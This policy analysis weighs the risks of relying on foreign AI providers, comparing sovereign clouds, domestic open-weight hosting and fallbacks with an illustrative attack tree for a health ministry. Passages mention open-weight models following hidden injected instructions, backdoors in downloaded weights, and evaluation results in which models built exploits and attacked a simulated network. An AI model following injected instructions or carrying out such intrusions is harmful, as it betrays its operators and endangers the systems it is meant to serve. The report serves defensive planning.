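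AI models are probably easier to replace than clouds. Many accept requests in similar formats, and a gateway program can send the same prompt to several providers. In a 2025 survey by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, 11% of companies building on AI models had changed provider within a year, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same one. The switching rates for AI models and clouds are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that AI customers are less tied to their providers than cloud customers are.

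If the ministry changed models, its main task would be testing. A new model may respond differently to the same instructions, so staff would have to repeat their checks of summaries against old case files. Connectors and stored conversations would add to the work, especially if the model came as part of a cloud package. Lu and colleagues argue that lock-in is a concern when governments buy AI services, but they do not measure it.

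### Catching up with a moving frontier

Losing a capability is also more serious when rebuilding it would be expensive. Woodward and Rogoyski, relying on a 2024 study by Epoch AI and others, say the cost of training the most advanced models grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year. That study's central estimate was 2.4. Meanwhile, matching any fixed level of performance becomes cheaper. Another 2024 study from Epoch AI estimated that better training methods halve the computing power needed about every eight months.

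Suppose that a leading model costs €1 billion to train today and both trends continue for three years. A leading model would then cost 2.4³ times as much, or €13.8 billion. The cost of matching today's leader would halve every eight months, or 4.5 times in three years, and fall to about €44 million (€1 billion divided by 2^4.5). Neither trend is certain to last, and the calculation leaves out cheaper chips, which would lower both figures.

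The price of using a model of a given quality falls even faster. Stanford's AI Index reported in 2025 that processing a million tokens with a model as good as GPT-3.5 cost $20 in November 2022 and 7 cents in October 2024.

A country that stops building models for several years loses its chance of leading, but it could still afford to train an adequate one later. One example is South Korea's A.X K1, which CNAS lists in its index of national AI projects. A group led by SK Telecom trained it from scratch in about 73 days on 1,024 to 1,536 Nvidia chips. At an assumed rent of $3 per chip per hour, that would cost $5 million to $8 million, excluding salaries, data and failed experiments. Many countries could pay that, but they couldn't quickly rebuild a team that knows how to do the work.

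An adequate model will do for summarising case files, because the task stays much the same from year to year. Cyber defenders need models that keep improving, because attackers use ever better ones.

### What national AI projects reveal

The CNAS index suggests that reliance is not already destroying national capability everywhere, because more countries are attempting their own models. It lists 184 government-backed projects outside the United States and China. As of June 2026, 21 of them were training models from scratch, more than twice as many as at the end of 2024. Most of the infrastructure and model projects still have a foreign partner, but the share without a disclosed one rose from 31% to 37% between April and August. About half of the new projects since January have no disclosed foreign partner.

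These figures are weaker evidence than they look because they count projects, not skilled people or good models. Some governments may also have started projects because they were already worried about dependence. The United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of disclosed investment. Only 9% of the projects build datasets, although datasets would help a country whose language foreign models handle badly.

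Many countries adapt a foreign open-weight model instead of training their own. Of the 25 projects that disclose their base model, 14 use Llama, from the American company Meta. CNAS (2026) adds that Chinese base models, largely absent before 2025, now appear in six countries. Adapting a model gives local engineers practice in preparing data, fine-tuning and testing, but hardly any in training one from scratch. The country builds only some of the capability it would need if it lost access to foreign models.

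### The case for using foreign AI heavily

The Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank that advises governments, argues that states fall behind mainly by failing to deploy AI. In its view, a country that waits for a domestic model loses years in which its officials could have learned which tasks AI does well and its start-ups could have built on competitive models. The institute isn't neutral, because it has received large donations from the foundation of Larry Ellison, who co-founded the cloud company Oracle, but its argument still deserves an answer on its merits.

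Some evidence supports it. The customer-support agents in the table used an AI assistant trained on the best agents' conversations, and the least experienced improved most. Part of the improvement lasted through outages, so the agents seem to have learned something from the assistant. Lu and colleagues also describe a strategy in which a government buys AI services at first while it builds its own talent and infrastructure. Vietnam, for example, works with Nvidia, Japan's NTT Data and China's Huawei, and has a partnership with the Canadian research institute Mila that helps train its specialists.

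A ban on foreign AI would also have drawbacks. A ministry might keep staff who can summarise case files by hand but do not know how to test or run an AI system. If the ministry later needed a domestic model urgently, those staff would be of little help in choosing one.

Supporters of rapid deployment largely look at what a country achieves with AI, while critics of dependence look at what it could do without it, so both can be right about the same ministry. The strategy of buying first works only if the government also spends money on training people, which is easy to postpone while the foreign service works well.

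### What data would decide

It would be better to compare offices within one country than to compare whole countries, which would not settle the dispute. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) presents India and the UAE as contrasting cases, for example, but they differ so much in population, talent and wealth that it would be impossible to isolate the effect of foreign AI.

A government could introduce the service in some offices, chosen at random, a year or two before others. It would test staff before the introduction and every year afterwards, with and without AI. Compared with offices still waiting, unaided results in the early offices should fall if the critics are right, and hold steady or rise if reliance builds skills. Giving some offices a domestic AI service would show whether the provider's nationality affects skill.

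The tests have to be large enough to detect a decline in reviewers' performance. If reviewers catch 80% of the errors planted in AI summaries, and the ministry wants a good chance of noticing a fall to 70%, it needs about 300 planted errors in each round of tests. With 50, it would probably miss the decline.

The government should also record how many specialists it employs, how many leave, and how long each office takes to resume work when a drill cuts off the service. It should track domestic suppliers' revenue and staff numbers as well as their market share, because a supplier can grow while its share falls. Europe's cloud companies grew even as their share halved. No government has published such a set of data for AI services.

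### Higher odds throughout the attack tree

Capability can decline without any attacker. In the ministry's attack tree, ten years of reliance left no working fallback and made staff worse at noticing tampering and manipulated answers. Together, these changes raised the yearly probability of harm from 16.0% to 19.8%.

The increase is fairly small because the ministry already had a 90% chance of having no working fallback, so it had little capability to lose. Suppose instead that it has prepared well and this chance is only 10%. Its yearly probability of harm then starts at 10.3%. Over ten years, the people who maintain the fallback leave and nobody repeats the tests, so the chance that it doesn't work rises to 50%. If the ministry also becomes as bad at noticing tampering and manipulated answers as in the earlier example, the yearly probability of harm rises to 16.3%, slightly more than if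 it had never bought the fallback and had kept its other skills.

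## What domestic hosting, open-weight models and fallbacks change

No remedy empties the ministry's attack tree. Each one removes or shrinks some leaves, and most add new ones.

| Remedy | What it removes or shrinks | What stays | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A foreign provider's "sovereign" region | Foreign data orders, to varying degrees | Dependence on the provider's software | Mistakes by a local operator, if there is one |
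| A licensed model on the ministry's machines | Foreign data orders, provider logs | The developer's power over licences and updates | Break-ins and outages at the ministry |
| An open-weight model on domestic servers | The same, plus stop orders and provider decisions | Backdoors from the developer, foreign chips | Break-ins, outages, tampered downloads |
| Several providers | Stops that affect only one of them | Orders that cover all of them | A second set of logs |
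| A negotiated access guarantee | Stop orders, if the host state keeps its word | Leaks, outages, tampering | A reason to postpone buying a fallback |
| Sorting work by sensitivity | Leaks of the most sensitive files | Stops for everything sent abroad | Files that officials sort wrongly |

### What a "sovereign" region removes

Meinhardt and colleagues sort the sovereign cloud offers of Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services (AWS) into three tiers. In the simplest, the American company runs the cloud and adds technical controls, such as encryption keys that the customer holds. These controls protect stored case files, but they don't protect prompts in use unless the service also offers confidential computing. They also don't prevent the company from obeying an order to stop the service.

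In the middle tier, a local company operates the cloud with American technology. France has two examples. S3NS, which the defence company Thales controls, runs on Google's software, and Bleu, a French joint venture, runs on Microsoft's. Meinhardt and colleagues describe this arrangement as a shield against the CLOUD Act. Google cannot hand over files it cannot reach, but it still writes the software, so an American order could end the updates. The AWS European Sovereign Cloud is separate from Amazon's other infrastructure, and only EU residents operate it, but Amazon owns it through German subsidiaries. Meinhardt and colleagues consider its legal shield narrower, and the CLOUD Act does cover foreign subsidiaries.

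The top tier is a cloud that runs inside the customer's own facility, cut off from the provider's global network and sometimes from the internet. Armed forces and intelligence services are the main buyers. Nobody can switch off such a system remotely if it is truly disconnected, but Meinhardt and colleagues report doubts about that. A buyer could test this by disconnecting the system for several months and recording which licences expire and which functions stop.

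A sovereign cloud also needs an AI model to run on it. OpenAI offers local hosting and adaptation to local languages through its OpenAI for Countries programme, and Meinhardt and colleagues counted 18 such initiatives in June 2026. But customers cannot inspect or modify the underlying model. OpenAI has also shelved its British data-centre project, so promised local capacity may not be built.

### How the EU grades sovereignty

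Buyers can compare these offers using the *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* (2025), which the European Commission wrote for a tender to supply cloud services to EU institutions. It gives a service a grade, called a SEAL level, on each of eight objectives, including legal exposure, data and AI, operations, and supply chain. The descriptions below draw on the Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework Implementation guidance*, published after the tender ended.

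| Level | Foreign control | If the foreign supplier withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| SEAL-0 | Complete, under foreign law | No protection |
| SEAL-1 | Complete; EU law applies on paper | No practical protection |
| SEAL-2 | Indirect | The service continues without updates or security patches |
| SEAL-3 | Marginal | The provider guarantees continuity |
| SEAL-4 | None | No critical foreign supplier exists |

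A service's overall level is the lowest it reaches on any objective. This suits an attack tree, where an attacker needs only one open route to satisfy an OR node. The European Commission also calculates a weighted score, but only to rank offers that have reached the minimum level. Supply chain counts for 20% of that score and legal exposure for 10%. A provider with no marks for legal exposure and full marks for everything else would score 90%, so a ministry should never use the score without the minimum level.

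The tender required SEAL-2. In the ministry's attack tree, that level makes the loss of service gradual instead of sudden. The service would survive a rupture with the host state, but every month without patches would make a break-in more likely. The ministry would gain time to move to another service, which would be valuable if it had one to move to.

AI services cannot currently provide all the protection that the higher levels describe. The guidance says SEAL-4 is not currently relevant because Europe depends on foreign chips and hardware. Yet it describes SEAL-3 as leaving member states with no exposure to export controls, which seems unlikely for a data centre that will need more Nvidia chips. SEAL-3 also calls for AI designed in the EU, so a French cloud running a Chinese open-weight model could apparently miss that level even if nobody in China could read the prompts or stop the service.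 The levels therefore assess where technology comes from as well as who controls it. They also depend largely on bidders' own declarations, which the Commission admits took considerable effort to check.

A binding version has been proposed but is not yet law. The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), proposed on 3 June, nine days before the order to Anthropic, would create EU-wide sovereignty levels for cloud services and require governments to assess which public tasks need which level. The Commission wants highly critical public tasks to run on sovereign services by 2035. The European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) summary explains that Parliament and the Council of member states have equal say over the text. Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026) reported on 11 November that members of the Parliament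 were pressing for more European control. A week later, the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) still listed the proposal as legislation in progress. Most of its rules would apply only a year after it enters into force, so they cannot bind the ministry before the end of 2027.

Critics disagree about whether the proposal is too strict or too weak. According to the Research Service, those calling it discriminatory are mostly non-EU companies and groups. In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, a study for the advocacy group Open Future, Warso and Irion (2026) expect the proposal to preserve the status quo because it treats dependence on foreign providers as an information security risk. The Commission's own account of earlier rules partly supports that worry. According to the Commission, enforcing data protection law led providers to find ways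 to comply but changed little in practice, and keeping data in the EU solved only part of the problem.

### Running the model at home

A ministry that runs the model on its own machines no longer sends prompts to a foreign provider. It can use a proprietary model under licence or an open-weight model, and the two differ mainly in who can end the ministry's use of the model.

A licensed model may need regular permission from its developer to run, for example through a program that contacts the developer's server or a key that expires each year. An export control order could then stop a model on the ministry's own premises almost as effectively as one in a foreign data centre. If the licence works offline for its full term, the ministry can keep using the model until the term ends. The ministry should also check whether it may examine the weights, because some developers supply them only in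 a sealed form.

Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model that the ministry has already downloaded. The June 2026 order worked because Anthropic's customers reached the model through Anthropic. If the company had published the weights, an order to Anthropic would not have stopped a copy running in Lyon. The ministry can also keep examining the file for backdoors, although no scanner can prove that the file has none.

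In return, the ministry or a domestic contractor takes over the work the provider used to do. It has to install patches, protect the logs, replace failed hardware and provide support at night. A large foreign provider may well do this better, since it has far more security staff. Tanner and colleagues warn that domestic systems may prove less secure and resilient than foreign ones, and that governments may be left with equipment they hardly use. Brookings and its partner institute CEPS both receive donations from large American technology companies, which they say do not influence their findings. The warning is still reasonable, and the ministry can account for it in its attack tree.

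### The tree with a fallback, domestic hosting or both

The ministry's tree gives a 16.0% yearly chance of at least one harm. All its inputs and the changes below are invented. A tested fallback lowers the chance that the ministry has nothing to switch to from 0.9 to 0.2. Domestic hosting of an open-weight model removes the leaves for foreign orders, provider decisions and traffic analysis, but doubles the chances of theft and tampering and makes a long outage five times as likely.

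| Leaf or branch | Baseline | Tested fallback | Domestic hosting | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign data order | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Theft from the operator | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Topic inferred from traffic | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Someone alters the model or software | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Foreign stop order | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Provider decides to stop | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
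| Long outage | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| No working fallback | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| **Data leakage** | 6.9% | 6.9% | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| **Undetected tampering** | 1.0% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| **Harmful loss of service** | 7.0% | 1.6% | 4.5% | 1.0% |
| **Manipulated answers** | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| **At least one harm** | **16.0%** | **11.1%** | **12.0%** | **8.7%** |

The fallback does slightly better than domestic hosting, although it does not change the chance of a leak. With domestic hosting alone, the ministry still loses service when its own servers fail.

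The gap between 11.1% and 12.0% is too small to base a decision on. Changing any one of these inputs puts domestic hosting ahead:

| Input | Value in the table | Domestic hosting comes out ahead if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign data order | 5% | above 6.2% |
| Foreign stop order | 5% | above 10% |
| Fallback does not work when needed | 20% | above 33% |
| Theft from the domestic operator | 4% | below 3.0% |
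| Long outage at the domestic operator | 5% | below 3.9% |

Raising the probabilities of the data order and the stop order from 5% to 6% each is enough to reverse the result. Traffic analysis can also reverse it. For an epidemic unit whose topic is itself secret, the chance that exposing the topic does harm might be 80% instead of 10%. The total would then be 17.3% with a foreign service and a fallback. It would stay at 12.0% with domestic hosting, as long as the requests never leave the ministry's own network, because someone could record packets sent between two buildings.

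The result for both remedies together is much less sensitive to the guesses. Together they outperform a fallback alone unless the yearly chance of theft from the domestic operator exceeds 6.4%, more than three times the figure for the foreign provider.

Domestic hosting reduces risk less for a newspaper than for a health ministry, because the newspaper's own government might demand its prompts. A health ministry can leave that leaf out of its attack tree. If the domestic demand is as likely to expose files as the foreign one was, the newspaper's total with domestic hosting is 15.5%, hardly better than the baseline. Unless the newspaper runs the model itself and keeps no logs, it may be safer with a provider in a state that has no interest in its sources.

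The figure of 0.2 for the fallback assumes real preparation. The ministry has to choose a model that the most likely orders cannot affect, rewrite its instructions for that model and test it on old case files. Several times a year, staff should switch to it without warning and use it for a day. The fallback also needs access to the same records, including the case files, or it will be no use in an outbreak. An open-weight model on a domestic server is a good fallback for a foreign service. If the domestic server is the main system, the fallback could be a second site. A foreign service would also do, but sensitive prompts would again go abroad whenever the ministry used it.

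### Other arrangements in the same tree

The partner-operated cloud could do better than either remedy alone because the ministry would keep a professional operator's low rates of theft and outage. If a local operator reduced the chances of an effective data order and an immediate stop order to 1% each, with the other leaves unchanged, the total would be 9.9%. But the 1% figures are hopeful assumptions, since no public case shows how such a cloud fares when the American government puts serious pressure on the company that writes its software.

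Using a licensed model that the developer can disable remotely would raise the total to 17.4%, above the baseline, because the ministry would take on the higher risks of running its own servers while remaining exposed to the stop order and the developer's decisions. With a licence that works offline, the total would be 12.0% until the licence ran out, the same as for an open-weight model.

Having several providers helps only if the ministry uses them well. Suppose it splits its everyday work between two foreign providers from different host states, and switching between them fails in a fifth of cases. Loss of service becomes rare, but each provider's logs, software and intruders are a separate source of risk. If these risks are independent, the total chance of harm in a year is 18.0%. Each leak would expose only some of the files, so the harm would be less severe. The ministry can avoid most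 of the extra exposure by keeping the second provider idle and testing it only with harmless or invented files.

A guarantee of access from the host state would affect only one leaf of the tree. Even a perfect promise never to order a stop would lower the total only to 12.1%, which is worse than with the fallback the ministry can buy without anyone's permission. Real promises would be weaker, because the host state would decide when an emergency justified an exception. The cloud companies' pledges to fight suspension orders in court are also limited, because a court may restore the service eventually, but the ministry needs it during the lawsuit. Guarantees are more useful for future chips and models, which no fallback can supply.

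Tanner and colleagues recommend a mixture of these measures, which they call "managed interdependence". A government maps its dependencies layer by layer, spreads them among suppliers and insists on common technical standards so that it can switch suppliers. This is sensible advice for a government as a whole, but a single ministry also has to consider that suppliers under the same host state's law are effectively one supplier when that state gives them an order.

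Sorting work by sensitivity lets the ministry combine several remedies. It could translate published guidelines with the strongest foreign model and summarise case files with a domestically hosted one. But if 2,000 requests a year contain case files and officials send 2% of them to the wrong system, 40 still go abroad. A small model on the ministry's network could check each prompt before it leaves, but it would also make mistakes. Separate applications for the two kinds of work are safer, especially if the one connected to the foreign service has no access to the case database.

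### What an open-weight model gives up

The strongest models are proprietary, so domestic hosting usually means accepting a weaker one. One of the better measurements of the gap comes from cybersecurity. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 16 July. Moonshot later published the weights under its own licence, which lets others run the model on their own machines, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

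The British and American institutes first gave the model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser and asked it to turn them into working attacks. Counting partial progress, Kimi K3 scored 32%, and GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model of June, scored 24%. Kimi K3 never produced the most serious kind of attack, which lets the attacker run any code on the victim's machine. The most capable proprietary models produced one for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

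The other test was a simulated company network, which a human expert would need about 20 hours to break into completely.

| Model | Average progress, out of 32 steps | Complete attacks in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | Not reported |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 |
| Most capable American models | 28.5 | 6 or 7 for the best two |

The institutes switched off the American models' safeguards for these tests, so a hospital's security team using the public versions might get less help than the figures suggest. They also ran only a few tests on Kimi K3, and ten attempts are too few for a precise success rate. Still, the differences are large and in the same direction.

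The gap is changing, however. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reported that the British institute also found in 2026 that open-weight models had come closer to proprietary ones in cybersecurity. Developers have released newer open-weight models since the July assessment, and proprietary models have improved too. The scores therefore apply to one month, and buyers should not rely on them for a purchase at the end of the year.

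They are also a poor guide to how well a model summarises measles cases. A ministry can measure the gap between the two models directly by having both summarise the same old files and asking epidemiologists to grade the results without knowing which model wrote them. The loss in quality may be small for summaries but serious for cyber defence, in which case the two jobs should use different models.

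A weaker model could also undo the benefit of domestic hosting by being easier to manipulate. The tree gives manipulated answers the same probability as before, but some open-weight models follow hidden instructions far more often than the best proprietary ones. If the yearly chance that someone manipulates an important answer rose from 10% to 33%, domestic hosting would be no safer than the original foreign service. The ministry should therefore test how often a model follows hidden instructions before comparing host states.

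Open weights also help attackers. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the tests, and its one complete success shows that it can take over small, poorly defended networks once someone gives it a way in. A ministry that moves its case files to a badly maintained server would create that kind of target.

### What domestic inference costs

Most of the cost comes from owning or renting capacity that sits idle. A model with a trillion parameters, the size of Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2, takes up about 500 gigabytes at four bits per parameter. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone fill most of four chips, and a standard server with eight chips leaves room for long prompts. Renting that server at an assumed $3 per chip per hour costs about $210,000 a year.

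If a foreign service charges $5 per million tokens and a request with forty case files uses 100,000 tokens, each request costs 50 cents. The ministry would have to process about 420,000 such requests a year before the server became cheaper, or about 900,000 if it had to hire two engineers at $120,000 each. These prices are also assumptions, but few health ministries would come near either number.

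The foreign provider is cheaper mainly because it shares its chips among customers in many time zones. A ministry that works about 2,000 hours a year would use its own server less than a quarter of the time. Several ministries could share a server, but they tend to be busy at the same hours, and an outage would affect all of them.

A fallback can be much cheaper. A smaller model that fits on one chip would cost about $26,000 a year at the same rental rate, plus staff time for the drills. Its summaries might be clumsier, but for a few weeks clumsy summaries are usually better than none. The ministry should reserve the chip in advance, because other customers would also be looking for one after a sudden stop order.

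### Chips, updates and the supply of new weights

Domestic hosting mostly delays the effects of foreign pressure and does not end the dependence. The ministry's existing chips would keep working after an export ban, but they eventually age and fail, and replacements come from the same few companies. Switching from Nvidia to another maker would require extensive software changes, according to Meinhardt and colleagues. Buying Chinese chips instead would shift the dependence to China.

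Updates are a more immediate problem. The drivers that operate the chips and much of the software that serves the model come from abroad, and the ministry needs security fixes for both. It can keep copies of everything it has installed. A domestic team can write its own fixes for open-source software, but the ministry would have to wait for Nvidia to fix its own proprietary components.

Model weights don't degrade, but a frozen model becomes outdated. Its training data contains nothing about diseases that appeared later, although officials can put new guidance into the prompt. It also stays vulnerable to attacks discovered later. The ministry therefore depends on somebody continuing to publish new models.

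The two large host states, the United States and China, currently have reasons to want other countries to use their models. A country that spreads its models gains influence over standards, and its companies gain customers for related services. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) describes how Washington and Beijing competed in July over whose models other countries should use. President Xi Jinping presented AI as a cooperative effort and promised to work with Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia through a new international organisation. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 likewise encourages American companies to publish open-weight models.

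Either the American or the Chinese government could start restricting open-weight releases. American export rules generally don't cover published technology, so Washington has little control over weights that are already public, but it could press companies not to publish new ones. A model that can take over a company network gives it an argument for doing so. China could add model weights to its list of controlled technologies. It added recommendation algorithms in 2020, which gave it a say in any sale of TikTok.

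Companies may also choose to stop publishing weights. Doing so gives away a product that cost a great deal to train, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in July 2025 that the company would have to be careful about what it made open. By then, many national AI projects had built on Meta's Llama models. They can keep the models they have, but Meta is not obliged to release newer ones openly.

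A ministry can prepare for a halt in new open-weight releases by storing the weights of several good models from different countries, along with the software that runs them and the licences under which it obtained them. Storage costs almost nothing compared with the chips. The ministry would then still have a choice of models that could summarise case files for years.
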